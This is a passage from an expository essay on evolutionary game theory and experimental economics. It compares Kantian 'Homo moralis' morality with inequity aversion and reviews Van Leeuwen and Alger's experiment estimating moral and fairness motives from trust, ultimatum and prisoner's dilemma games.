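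One reply is that the relevant assortativity may be cultural. Two strangers from the same society can share a norm because they learned it from the same sources, as Alger and Weibull's business students shared the values of their ethics course. Akdeniz and colleagues cite a study by Bell, Richerson and McElreath which found that human groups differ more culturally than genetically, and they accept that this may set humans apart. But cultural similarity isn't enough, because in the 2020 imitation scenario neighbours also compete for imitators, and this competition outweighs the effect of their shared preferences.

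Defenders can also reply that the comparison is only valid for species that can do the reasoning. Akdeniz and colleagues grant that only humans may have the cognitive abilities to reach the equilibria in these models. But defenders can't rely on this reply too much, because a utility function in this theory only describes choices, and Alger and Lehmann apply theirs to any organism that fits the life cycle in their model.

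The case for hidden preferences as the default rests on particular kinds of interaction. Alger and Lehmann's examples are a single encounter between perfect strangers and dealings between family members who know only how they are related. The second is narrower than family life, in which people usually know much more about each other. People who are good at reading motives in general may still be unable to tell how much weight a new partner puts on morality, particularly if that partner has a reason to pretend. A little visibility also need not overturn the results. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that under random matching, their conclusion about selfish behaviour still holds approximately when people only occasionally see each other's preferences.

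If preferences evolved while hidden, people should give the same weight to the effect of their actions on others' fitness in every game with the same relatedness. If preferences evolved while visible, that weight should be higher in games where efforts are complements and lower where they are substitutes. Alger and Lehmann cite experiments by Levy and Lo (2022) in which people who couldn't see each other's preferences appeared to follow the hidden-preference rule. A sharper test would compare how the same people behave in games with complementary efforts and games with substitutable ones.

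## Whether the predicted concern is fairness

The third motive in the 2020 theorem and a concern for fairness both compare a person's own payoff with the neighbour's, but they differ when the person is ahead. A fair-minded person would then like to give some of the lead away, whereas someone with the third motive and a positive λ would like to increase it.

### The theorem in an experimenter's terms

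Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, use a utility function that joins the Fehr–Schmidt model to Homo moralis. Without its terms for reciprocity, it is

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) − α·max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − β·max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0) + κ·π(x, x).

If chance affects the outcome, each term is an average over the possible outcomes. As before, α is the dislike of being behind, β the dislike of being ahead and κ the degree of morality.

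Alger and colleagues leave their own function in a different form, but one step of algebra makes the two comparable. Dividing the three-motive function by 1 − λ changes nobody's choices as long as λ is below 1, and it gives

(1 − r)·π(x, y) + r·π(x, x) + [λ(1 − r)/(1 − λ)]·[π(x, y) − π(y, x)].

The last term rewards each unit of lead at the same rate as it penalizes each unit of shortfall. The two functions therefore match when

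κ = r and α = −β = λ(1 − r)/(1 − λ).

If λ is positive, α is positive and β is negative. Such a person dislikes being behind and enjoys being ahead, which amounts to spite. If λ is negative, the signs reverse and the person is an altruist. Inequity aversion requires both α and β to be positive, and no values of r and λ produce that.

The table translates the four scenarios worked out earlier for villages of two adults.

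| Scenario | κ | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes, no adults survive | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Genes, half of adults survive | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Genes, war risk 0.4 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Imitation, no loyalty to parents | 0.14 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

In the second row, r is 5/19 and λ is 1/7, so κ is about 0.26 and α is (1/7 × 14/19)/(6/7), or about 0.12. If chance lets one of two such neighbours give up one unit so that the other gains b, the giver values each unit of the other's gain at κ − α, or 0.14, because they imagine being on the receiving end but also dislike losing ground. They value each unit they give up at 1 + α, or 1.12. They therefore give if b is above 8, whether the neighbour is richer or poorer. By contrast, a Fehr–Schmidt player with α = 1 and β = 0.5 gives whenever b is above 1 if comfortably ahead, but never gives if behind.

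The third motive can even prevent behaviour that looks fair. In the earlier example, chance gives one person 10 units of wealth and the other 2, and well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. A rich Homo moralis with κ = 5/19 gives the poorer person half a unit. With α = 0.12 and β = −0.12 added, the rich person keeps all 10 units.

### Why equality has no special place

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the weight on the other player's payoff changes sign at the point where the two payoffs are equal. The island model has no such change, because a neighbour's gain affects one's own fitness almost equally whether the neighbour is slightly richer or slightly poorer. A concern for the worse-off would need something more, such as the wars in which a village is only as strong as its poorest members.

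The difference also shows up when chance divides the money. Suppose two people can either take 5 each or toss a coin for 10. Someone with the three motives is indifferent, because the average payoffs are the same and neither person is ahead on average. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes prefers 5 each, because the coin toss always leaves one of them ahead. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, the coin toss is worse than 5 each by 5(α + β), and in the theorem α + β is always zero.

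Van Leeuwen and Alger cite the 2020 theorem as a reason to expect a Kantian concern, but let α and β take any values. This is sensible because it allows the data to contradict the theorem, and many of their participants disliked being ahead. But "social preferences plus morality" is a much broader family than the one Alger and colleagues derived, which contains only the cases where α = −β. Evidence that people combine inequity aversion with morality would support the theorem's prediction about morality but count against its prediction about social concern.

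### A dislike of being behind can pay

Inequity aversion may have evolved for other reasons. Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, consider a large population in which random pairs divide a pie of size 1. Sometimes they play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share and the responder can accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Otherwise they play the dictator game, in which the offer is final. Each player is equally likely to be the proposer, and proposers can see how much their partner dislikes inequality.

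In the dictator game, generosity only costs money, so selection removes any aversion to inequality strong enough to affect offers. In the ultimatum game, a responder who visibly hates getting less than the proposer gets better offers, as the commitment account predicts. But the same person loses money if the aversion also makes them a generous proposer.

If a single number governs a person's aversion in both roles and both games, the outcome depends on how the proposer's discomfort grows with the lead. If each further unit of lead bothers proposers less than the last, they end up offering a quarter of the pie in the ultimatum game and nothing in the dictator game. If each further unit bothers them more, they offer about 0.41 of the pie in the ultimatum game. Real generosity, giving when one could keep everything, evolves only in this second case, and only if more than about 80% of all encounters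 are ultimatum games. Beyond that threshold, offers rise in both games.

Even this limited generosity disappears if the two aversions can evolve separately. The dislike of being behind, α, grows to a positive value, while the dislike of being ahead, β, stays close to zero. Güth and Napel found the same when they added a third person who has no say in the division. A responder who slightly dislikes being better off than this person gains at first, because the proposer has to offer the responder more to compensate. In the long run, though, the proposer and responder take half each and the third person gets nothing.

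Other models with more than one kind of problem give similarly mixed results. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2006), in *Reciprocity*, use the same two games but also let people care about repaying kindness and unkindness. They find that people evolve a strong preference for reciprocity but little interest in equity as such. Müller, in *The evolution of inequality aversion in a simplified game of life*, finds that inequality-averse people have an advantage in a cooperation dilemma but a disadvantage in a distribution problem that favours them, where a selfish person would take the larger share.

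Adding universalization to Güth and Napel's model would be hard without changing the theorem. Inequality aversion is advantageous in their model because partners see it and respond, while the theorem assumes that partners cannot see each other's preferences. A combined model would need visible preferences and related partners, and Alger and Lehmann's results suggest that the degree of morality would then vary from game to game.

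Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, fit better because interaction in their model is anonymous. They prove that a preference for punishing unfair offers succeeds if people interact in small groups, and that people then almost always split equally, though they add that "true fairness" is not the reason. Groups are small in the island model too, and a positive α gives people a similar motive to punish. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Social preferences or moral concerns*, combine the social and moral motives and find that people reject positive offers if and only if they are spiteful. Spite and morality together could thus produce equal splits even if no one wants equality.

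### Learning to demand half

In Torsell's model in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, a dislike of inequality in both directions evolves even though preferences are hidden and pairs form at random. Two players divide 10 units by each demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and neither gets anything if the demands add up to more than 10. Selfish players care only about what they receive. Fair-minded players subtract a quarter of the gap between the two payoffs from their own payoff, whoever is ahead, so α and β are both 0.25. Each pair plays 50 rounds. The players start with random expectations about what their partner will demand, adjust them to the partner's demands so far, and choose whichever demand then looks best.

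Against a selfish partner, a fair-minded player earns 236 on average over the 50 rounds and a selfish player earns 228. Against a fair-minded partner, the fair-minded player earns 234 and the selfish player 223. Fair-minded players therefore do better against both types, and they take over under any process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster. They also took over in 990 of 1,000 simulated populations of 200 people.

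Part of the advantage comes from speed. Two fair-minded players settle into a stable pair of demands after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish players, so they waste less. Fair-minded players are also stubborn, demanding 2.5 only when almost certain that the partner will demand 7.5. When a mixed pair settles on an unequal division, the fair-minded player gets the larger share more than three times as often as the selfish one.

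In Torsell's model, fair-minded players gain from how quickly players reach an equilibrium and from which one they reach. This appears to conflict with the theorems in which selfishness resists invasion when preferences are hidden and matching is random, but those theorems compare people who are already in equilibrium.

Universalization would be easy to add here, since the model already has hidden preferences. The result also holds at any degree of assortativity. Rare fair-minded players in a selfish population earn between 234 and 236, depending on how often they meet each other, while the residents earn 228.

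It is less clear that the model favours fairness in particular. A pure universalizer always demands 5, because two demands of 5 give each player more than two demands of 2.5 or of 7.5. Torsell also tried stronger aversions, up to α = β = 1, and at that strength the fair-minded always demand 5 as well. They earn 250 with each other and 240 against selfish players, and against every type in the simulations they do better than players with any weaker aversion. Pure universalizers would earn the same. Fehr and Schmidt considered an aheadness aversion of 1 implausible.

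Torsell points out that the model has only two types and one game, and that inequity aversion may be a handicap in other games. Since α and β are always equal, the simulations also can't show whether someone who minded being behind but not being ahead would do even better. The size of the advantage also varies, and when the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, the average payoffs of the two types differ by no more than about one unit over 50 rounds. Torsell also describes a related bargaining game by Kim and Lee, in which inequity aversion evolved when players knew their partner's type but not when they were uncertain about it.

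### Fairness as one of five moral foundations

Avataneo, Norman and Persico (2025), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Moral Foundations*, give fairness its strongest theoretical support. They start from a theory by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues that people base moral judgements on five foundations, namely care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Avataneo and colleagues turn each foundation into an extra reward in games with two players and two actions. The "Kantian action" is the one that gives each player the highest payoff if both choose it.

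| Foundation | Response to the other player that earns the reward |
|---|---|
| Care | The one that leaves the other best off |
| Fairness | The one that makes payoffs most equal |
| Loyalty | The kindest one if the other took the Kantian action, otherwise the harshest |
| Authority | The one that gives the greatest advantage over the other |
| Sanctity | The Kantian action, whatever the other does |

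Their version of sanctity corresponds to Homo moralis. They justify the unusual label by arguing that disgust first evolved to stop people from spreading disease, which is a case of doing what is best for the community at one's own expense.

Pairs form at random, and partners can see each other's preferences. A preference is stable if a few mutants with any other preference cannot earn more than the residents who hold it. Apart from a few special cases, fairness and loyalty are stable in every game that has a stable preference at all. In hawk-dove, only these two of the five are stable, though sanctity is stable in the prisoner's dilemma.

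However, the reward must be the right size, which depends on the game's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma from the discussion of Homo moralis, two cooperators get 5 each, while a lone defector gets 7 and the partner 2. The moral reward for cooperating with a cooperator must be exactly 2. With a smaller reward, residents would defect on each other. With a larger one, they would keep cooperating with mutants who sometimes defect. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, β must be 0.4, which reduces the value of defecting from 7 to 5. If the lone defector got 8 instead, β would have to be 0.5. A person's aversion to inequality would therefore have to change from game to game, whereas the weights in the three-motive function stay the same.

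Avataneo and colleagues also show that fairness and sanctity together can generate almost every stable preference in almost every game, as can care and loyalty. The first pair resembles a mixture of inequity aversion and universalization. But each person in the model follows only one principle, so the model shows that fair-minded people and universalizers can coexist in some games, not that one person would combine both motives.

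The result also depends on people seeing each other's preferences. If they usually but not always do, hawk-dove has no stable preference. The prisoner's dilemma also has none if one player may see the other's preferences without revealing their own. The case for fairness is thus most fragile in these two kinds of games, which are the only two-action games where a stable moral principle can raise payoffs above those of selfish players.

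Avataneo and colleagues predict more sanctity and less care in countries that rely more on markets. They test both predictions with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Their reasoning is that in a large market, one trader's choice makes no difference to another trader's payoff, so care has no effect. Sanctity can have any strength there, because it leads to the same trade that a selfish person would make. In a prisoner's dilemma, care is stable and sanctity must be moderate.

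They measure sanctity with an index that is higher for people who rank democracy and free speech above low prices and law and order. They measure care with a question about how important it is to help people living nearby, and each country's market orientation with an average of four World Economic Forum scores. Both predictions hold across countries.

Neither test involves fairness, and the measures are loose. Valuing free speech above low prices is quite different from always taking the Kantian action. Wealth could explain the pattern for sanctity, because richer countries tend to have more developed markets and their citizens can better afford to put other values ahead of low prices. Selfish people and universalizers also make the same choice in the market game, so even a perfect measure of market behaviour could not distinguish them.

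## How an experiment can tell morality from fairness

Evolutionary theory can support morality combined with spite, with altruism or with a dislike of inequality, so only evidence about people's choices can show which combination they have. But the same generous act may come from fairness, altruism or morality, and economists can't tell these motives apart with many of the games they use to measure social preferences.

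### What dictator games leave open

Suppose a donor can give away any part of a sum of money, and each euro given becomes m euros for the recipient. Both players decide how much they would give before one of them is picked at random to be the donor. Van Leeuwen and Alger show that an altruist who puts weight β on the recipient's payoff and 1 − β on their own gives everything if β/(1 − β) is above 1/m, and otherwise nothing. *Homo moralis* gives everything if κ is above 1/m. An altruist with β = 0.2 and *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.25 therefore make the same choice whatever m is. The altruist values the money the recipient would get, while *Homo moralis* values the same amount because they imagine receiving it themselves.

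The problem remains when people have several motives at once. If payoffs are proportional to money, someone with behindness aversion α, aheadness aversion β and moral motive κ makes the same choices in these games as someone with no moral motive whose behindness aversion is (α − κ)/(1 + κ) and whose aheadness aversion is (β + κ)/(1 + κ). If α, β and κ are all 0.25, these come to 0 and 0.4, so no number of such games can distinguish this person from someone who only dislikes being ahead.

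### Why players should not know their role

In a trust game, a trustor decides whether to hand over money, and a trustee decides whether to return it. They face different choices, so it isn't clear what universalizing would mean. Experimenters solve this by giving each player an equal chance of either role and asking for a plan that covers both. The game is then symmetric, and a player can ask what would happen if both followed the same plan. Fosgerau and Weibull take the same approach to consumers who value a good differently. Their moral consumer universalizes a rule for when to buy, based on the price and their own valuation, rather than a single purchase.

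Without role uncertainty, κ may have no effect. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024), in *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation*, consider games in which one player can gain at a passive player's expense. In one, the active player starts with 150 and the passive player with 100, and the active player can gain 15 by making the other lose 20. Taking the money widens the gap between them by 35. With β = 0.4, an active player who knows her role takes it, because the 15 she gains is more than the 14 (0.4 × 35) she subtracts for the wider gap. If she has to decide before learning her role and has κ = 0.25, she also counts a quarter of the 20 she would lose if the roles were reversed and the other player did the same, which is enough to stop her from taking the money.

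A player who knows her role may still consider that she could have had the other one. In this example, she leaves the money alone if she thinks the chance of that was more than one in six. Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe's experiment compares choices with and without an explicit reminder of role uncertainty. This comparison can reveal a moral motive that would not show up in a single dictator game.

Role uncertainty may also change the behaviour experimenters want to measure. Van Leeuwen and Alger cite an experiment by Iriberri and Rey-Biel in which role uncertainty made dictators less selfish and more inclined to maximize the total payoff. They warn that their design might therefore overstate social preferences, though they suggest that a Kantian motive could cause the effect.

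Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, proposes a form of universalization that doesn't need role uncertainty. A player imagines the other person making an equal sacrifice, meaning that both give up the same amount of utility relative to their own favourite outcome. This requires comparing utility between people, but Salonia argues that role uncertainty does too. The two methods can lead to different choices. If two people want to meet but prefer different events, a universalizer who is uncertain about their role wants both to go to the same event, whoever prefers it. Under equal sacrifice, each person chooses at random, so they miss each other half the time.

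### A trust game that separates the motives

In one of Van Leeuwen and Alger's trust games, both players get 30 if the trustor doesn't invest. If the trustor invests, the trustee can return money, which gives both players R, or keep it, which gives the trustee 90 and the trustor 10. A hypothetical player is sure that her partner would invest as trustor but keep the money as trustee. She doesn't mind being behind (α = 0), dislikes being ahead (β = 0.4) and has a degree of morality of 0.25.

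Suppose R is 70 and she plans to invest and to return money. She expects 10 as trustor and 70 as trustee, or 40 on average. If both players followed her plan, she would get 70, so her utility is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. If she instead plans to return money but not to invest, she expects 50 on average and would get 30 if both players did the same, so her utility is 45. Plans to keep the money also carry a penalty of 16, because half the time she ends up 80 ahead.

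| Plan | κ = 0.25, R = 50 | κ = 0.25, R = 70 | κ = 0, R = 50 | κ = 0, R = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, return | 35 | **47.5** | 30 | 40 |
| Invest, keep | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Don't invest, return | **37.5** | 45 | 40 | **50** |
| Don't invest, keep | 36.5 | 36.5 | **44** | 44 |

Raising the reward from 50 to 70 makes the moral player invest, although she is certain that her partner won't return anything. Her choice switches at a reward of 60. The reward affects her choice even though she doesn't expect to get it as trustor, because she would get it if both players followed her plan.

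Without the moral motive, she doesn't invest at either reward, because investing lowers her utility as trustor by 20 + 80α, which doesn't depend on R. A strong enough altruist, with α below −0.25, would invest at both rewards, but no combination of α and β makes a player with this belief change her decision when the reward changes.

When κ is zero, her choice as trustee does change from keeping to returning, because her partner invests and she can therefore bring about the reward. Van Leeuwen and Alger say that a player without a moral motive should follow the same strategy at both rewards if she expects her partner to keep the money. That holds for her decision whether to invest, but it holds for her whole strategy only if she also expects her partner not to invest.

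The moral player's decision as trustor also depends on what she would do as trustee. If she planned to keep the money, universalizing her plan would give her 10 or 90 with equal probability, and R would again make no difference. Experimenters therefore need to use what economists call the strategy method, asking every participant for a choice at every point in the game, including points that play may never reach.

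Universalization can also lead a trustee who doesn't mind being ahead to return money. When R is 70, returning money raises the total payoff from 100 to 140, and a player who invests and has β = 0 returns money if κ is above 1/3. When R is 50, the total is 100 either way, so universalization gives no reason to return anything.

Morality can even lead to choices that look perverse. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees this choice before making their own. Van Leeuwen and Alger include a version in which mutual cooperation pays 45 each and mutual defection 15 each, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 10. *Homo moralis* with κ = 0.2 defects when moving first, and when moving second cooperates only if the other player has defected. If both players follow this plan, they earn 100 in total, more than the 90 from mutual cooperation.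 Van Leeuwen and Alger compare this type with four others, none of which follows the same plan: a selfish player, a behindness-averse player, an altruist, and an altruist who also reciprocates.

Salonia gives a more general reason why no preference about outcomes can replace universalization. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Both get 1 if they both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right. Otherwise they get nothing. A pure universalizer always chooses left. If she expects her partner to choose left or middle with equal probability, left gives them an even chance of 1 each, while middle would certainly give them nothing. If she expects middle or right with equal probability, left certainly gives them nothing, while middle would give them an even chance of 1 each. No consistent ranking of outcomes, whether selfish, altruistic or fair, allows her to choose left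 over middle in both cases. However, an observer has to know what she expects to see the contradiction.

### Why experimenters need to know what players expect

A purely selfish trustor can switch just as the moral player does. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance his partner will return money. Investing then gives him 26 on average when R is 50 and 34 when R is 70, compared with 30 from not investing. An experimenter who wrongly assumed he expected no return would mistake his self-interest for morality.

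Expectations may also change with the reward. Van Leeuwen and Alger's participants expected 19% of trustees to return money when R was 50, and 31% when it was 70. So when R rises, a selfish trustor both gets more if the partner returns money and considers this more likely.

To see how much participants' stated beliefs matter, Van Leeuwen and Alger replaced them with the true frequencies of each choice. When they divided participants into two types, the estimated κ of one type rose from 0.10 to 0.49, and the model fitted the choices less well. Asking about beliefs can also affect behaviour. In public-goods experiments, one study found that it reduced contributions, another that it increased them, and a third that it had no effect.

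### Reciprocity and the pleasure of giving

A trustee may return money to reward the trustor for investing. Van Leeuwen and Alger allow for this by letting a partner's first move change α and β. They call the move nice if it leaves open the outcome with the highest total payoff. After a nice move, a reciprocal player should be more bothered by being ahead. In the trust game, reciprocity affects only the trustee's decision. It could lead the player without a moral motive to return money when R is 50, but it wouldn't make her invest when R is 70.

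People might also enjoy trusting others. Economists call this pleasure a warm glow, and Fosgerau and Weibull distinguish it from universalization because it comes from the act itself, regardless of what would happen if others did the same. A fixed warm glow would make the player in the example invest at both rewards or at neither.

### False consensus and magical thinking

Someone who responds to what would happen if both players acted alike may expect the other player to act alike. Psychologists call it false consensus when people overestimate how many others would choose as they do. A person who returns money as trustee might therefore expect other trustees to return it too, and invest out of self-interest when playing the investor. Measuring beliefs deals with this possibility as long as people report them honestly, because the exaggerated expectation then becomes part of the player's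 expected payoff and κ accounts only for the behavior that remains.

Magical thinking is harder to rule out. Daley and Sadowski (2017), in *Magical thinking*, describe players who behave as if choosing an action made their opponent more likely to choose it too. Each player assigns some probability to the opponent matching their action and otherwise expects the opponent to choose independently. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives the same formula as *Homo moralis*, with that probability in place of κ. Evidential decision theory, a related view in philosophy, leads to the same choices without any belief that one player influences the other, because if the other player reasons as I do, my cooperation is evidence that they will cooperate too.

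Van Leeuwen and Alger argue that biased beliefs of either kind would show up in players' expected payoffs, not in κ. Their argument is convincing for false consensus but only partly convincing for magical thinking. For example, a magical thinker with no social preferences might play the trust game with a reward of 70, believing there is a 40% chance that her partner will follow whatever plan she chooses and that otherwise the partner will invest and keep. Her best plan is to invest and return, which she expects to earn 52 on average, compared with 50 if she invests and keeps.

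She might say there is a 40% chance that she will get money back from her partner. That would explain why she invests, but not why she returns money herself, which costs her 20 if her partner's plan is fixed. She returns it because she thinks that keeping it would make her partner keep it too. A single stated belief doesn't show how her expectations would have changed if she had chosen differently, so her belief that she influences her partner could affect an estimate of κ or β. Salonia shows that universalizers, by contrast, hold ordinary beliefs that don't depend on their own choice, but this helps more with telling the two theories apart than with telling apart the people in an experiment.

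Some of the evidence Daley and Sadowski collect suggests that people think magically. In a study by Shafir and Tversky, 37% of people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when both players chose at once, but only about 15% did so after learning that the other player had cooperated. A magical thinker can't influence a choice someone has already made. Universalization might also explain this result, since people who know they are moving second may no longer imagine themselves in the other role. It is less able to explain a result from Morris and colleagues, who found that people cooperated more when they moved first than second, even though the second player couldn't see the first move. Evidential reasoning can't explain that difference either.

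Coin tosses offer a better test. In Rubinstein's game, where two people who choose the same action get nothing, a pure universalizer prefers tossing a coin to choosing either action. Daley and Sadowski's magical thinker expects a matching partner to copy whichever action the coin selects, so tossing it can't be better than both actions. Preferring the coin violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, and Salonia proposes testing for universalization through choices of this kind. But the test would detect only people who universalize whole plans, because those who universalize single actions, like the version of *Homo moralis* that loses to altruists in Akdeniz and colleagues' examples, would see no benefit in the coin.

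## The main test: eighteen games and three estimated motives

Van Leeuwen and Alger designed their experiment to estimate three weights for each person: behindness aversion α, aheadness aversion β and the degree of morality κ. They collected choices from 136 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and published the results in 2024. Every type of participant they identified has a positive κ. Whether the participants' social concern also looks like fairness or spite depends on what one assumes about their attitudes to risk.

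### Eighteen games in both roles

Each participant played six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six trust games and six ultimatum games in random order. In the ultimatum games, a proposer chooses between an equal split of 100 points and an unequal one, which ranges from 60–40 to 85–15 across the six games. The responder can refuse only the unequal split, in which case both players get 10 points. A point was worth 17 cents, so the highest payoff in any game, 90 points, was worth about €15.

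Participants chose a plan for both roles in every game and then guessed what share of the other people in the room would make each choice. They earned money for their decisions in one game and for accurate guesses in another, both selected at random at the end. Because these were different games, participants could not hedge against a bad partner by guessing pessimistically. A session lasted about an hour and participants earned €18.80 on average.

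| Game | Choice | Share of participants | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate when moving first | 30% | 33% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 28% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate after defection | 6% | 11% |
| Trust game | Invest | 44% | 42% |
| Trust game | Return money | 33% | 28% |
| Ultimatum game | Propose the equal split | 51% | 50% |
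| Ultimatum game | Accept the unequal split | 91% | 83% |

These averages count against the simplest explanations. A selfish trustee never returns money, but a third of the participants did. Homo moralis with κ = 0.2 returns money when the reward is high enough, but proposes the unequal split in all six ultimatum games. Both splits total 100 points, so universalization gives no reason to prefer the equal one if responders are likely to accept either. Half of the proposals were equal, so something other than morality must have mattered too, such as a dislike of being ahead or a fear of refusal.

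### How choices become estimates

People make mistakes and have passing whims, so no utility function will match all of a person's choices. Van Leeuwen and Alger therefore use a logit model, in which better plans are more likely but not certain. If u(x) is the utility of plan x, the probability that a person chooses it is

exp(u(x)/ν) / Σ exp(u(x′)/ν),

where the sum covers every possible plan, eight in the prisoner's dilemmas and four in the other games. The number ν measures noise. When it is close to zero, people nearly always choose the best plan, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random.

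In the trust game with a reward of 70, the moral player from the previous section assigned utilities of 47.5, 45, 36.5 and 34 to her four plans. With ν = 7, roughly the value for the participants as a whole, she would choose the best plan 49% of the time, the second-best 34%, the third-best 10% and the worst 7%. The method finds the values of α, β, κ and ν that make a person's 18 plans most probable.

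Eighteen plans are not many for estimating four numbers. Van Leeuwen and Alger tested the method on simulated players whose preferences they knew. Most estimates came near the true values when the noise was 5, close to the median participant's 4.5, but many were far off when it was 20.

They also pooled the participants to get more reliable estimates. The simplest way is to treat all the choices as if one person, called a representative agent, had made them. A finite mixture model instead assumes that the population contains a fixed number of types, say two, without specifying in advance what they are like or who belongs to them. A computer starts with a guess about the types, calculates how likely each person is to belong to each one, re-estimates the types using those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The result is a set of weights for each type and an estimate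 of its share of the population. Because the researcher chooses the number of types, they are a convenient summary and may not correspond to distinct kinds of people.

### The individual estimates

For 24 of the 136 participants, at least one of the three estimates was above 2 or below −2, and some were in the tens of thousands. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest that these people followed a rule outside the model or chose too erratically for any utility function to fit, and leave them out of the main results, which cover the other 112.

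| Weight | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behindness aversion (α) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 | −0.19 | 1.06 |
| Aheadness aversion (β) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −1.55 | 1.08 |
| Degree of morality (κ) | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.72 |

The exclusions have little effect on the typical values. With all 136 participants, the medians are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.11, and the estimates for the representative agent and the types also barely change. But the conclusions are less certain for the excluded 18%, whose motives remain unknown.

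People with a higher α also tend to have a higher κ, with a rank correlation of 0.43. The correlation is −0.22 between β and κ and −0.24 between α and β. This pattern could mean that moral people especially mind being behind, but estimation error could also produce it. In dictator games, as the previous section showed, a higher κ has the same effect on choices as a lower α and a higher β. If some of the evidence from these 18 games has the same ambiguity, overestimating someone's κ would lead to overestimating their α and underestimating their β, which would give all three correlations the signs they have.

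### Two or three types, all of them moral

The representative agent has α = 0.16, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10. With these weights, a donor who is well ahead of the recipient, and who decides before learning who will be the donor, would give up a euro only if the recipient got more than €2.24. Without the moral motive, the recipient would have to get more than €3.17. If the donor were behind, no gain to the recipient would be large enough, because α is greater than κ.

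| Model | Share | α | β | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Two types | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Three types | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

In the two-type model, the larger group combines inequity aversion with morality, while the smaller group dislikes being behind but not being ahead. The three-type model keeps the smaller group almost unchanged and splits off some people who dislike only being ahead. Of two common statistical criteria, one favors two types and the other favors three, and both reject four. The types differ a great deal in their social concerns, but κ stays between 0.09 and 0.15. With standard errors of 0.01 to 0.04, it is clearly above zero for every type.

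The types also behave differently. Members of the larger group in the two-type model invest and return money in 43% of trust games. Members of the smaller group do neither in 83% of them, and they plan to defect whatever happens in 84% of the prisoner's dilemmas. It may seem odd to assign both groups the same degree of morality.

The ultimatum games help explain it. Take the game with the 85–15 split and a member of the smaller group, with α = 0.18 and κ = 0.10, who proposes the unequal split herself. Without the moral motive, she would refuse that split from others, because accepting brings her 5 more points than refusing but leaves her 70 behind. But if both players followed her plan, they would average 50 points by accepting and only 10 by refusing. If she thinks 45% of proposers choose the unequal split, as participants did on average, accepting lowers her utility by 1.8 through the other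 two motives but raises it by 4 through universalization, so she accepts.

In the data, hardly anyone proposed an unequal split while planning to refuse one. We would expect this consistency between roles from people who universalize, but it doesn't prove that they do. Self-interest also leads people to accept unequal splits, and people who strongly dislike inequality in both directions would propose equal splits and refuse unequal ones. The case for κ in this group depends on how well the three weights together account for all 18 games. For example, a selfish player with accurate beliefs would invest in three of the six trust games, and this group invested much less often. In the model, a dislike of being behind explains the difference, and κ is then needed to explain why the same people accept small offers.

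### How much morality adds

Van Leeuwen and Alger compare models with and without κ using a score that rises with poor fit, extra parameters, and unclear assignment of people to types, so lower is better. They also estimate each model on 17 games and predict people's plans in the remaining one. This is a stricter test because fitting chance patterns in the 17 games doesn't improve a model's predictions for the other. Random guessing would be right 20.8% of the time.

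| Motives in addition to self-interest | Score, two types | Score, three types | Correct predictions, individual estimates | Correct predictions, three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 48.8% | 48.9% |
| α and β | 4,624 | 4,606 | 55.2% | 54.2% |
| α, β and κ | 4,557 | 4,532 | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| α, β and reciprocity | 4,542 | 4,499 | 59.1% | 55.3% |
| All of these | 4,482 | 4,442 | 58.8% | 55.2% |

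Adding κ to the two-type model lowers the score by 67 points, adding reciprocity lowers it by 82, and adding both lowers it by 143. The combined drop is almost the sum of the separate ones, so morality and reciprocity seem to explain different parts of people's behaviour. Including reciprocity also leaves the estimates of κ nearly unchanged. However, in the reciprocity estimates, people in the smaller group appear to mind being ahead less after a partner has treated them kindly, which is the opposite of what reciprocity should mean.

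The gain in prediction is much smaller. With individual estimates, adding κ to a model with α and β improves prediction by only 0.3 percentage points, while adding reciprocity improves it by 3.9. With three types, adding κ improves it by 1.6 points.

Comparing the estimates with the dictator-game formulas suggests why. The formulas imply that someone with the representative agent's weights would appear to have α = 0.05 and β = 0.31 in a model without κ. When Van Leeuwen and Alger leave κ out, they estimate 0.06 and 0.32. A weaker dislike of being behind and a stronger dislike of being ahead can therefore reproduce most of morality's effect on choices in these games. The evidence for κ comes from the choices that these two changes cannot reproduce.

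A positive κ for every type does not mean that every person shows one. Van Leeuwen and Alger also looked for the combination of motives that best describes each participant, with a penalty for every parameter. The best combination included κ for 21 of the 112 people, α for 28 and β for 77. Pure self-interest was best for another 21. Weak motives are hard to detect with only 18 games per person, so these counts probably understate how many people have each motive. Still, aheadness aversion is much easier to detect in individual behaviour than morality is.

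### Risk aversion turns fairness into spite

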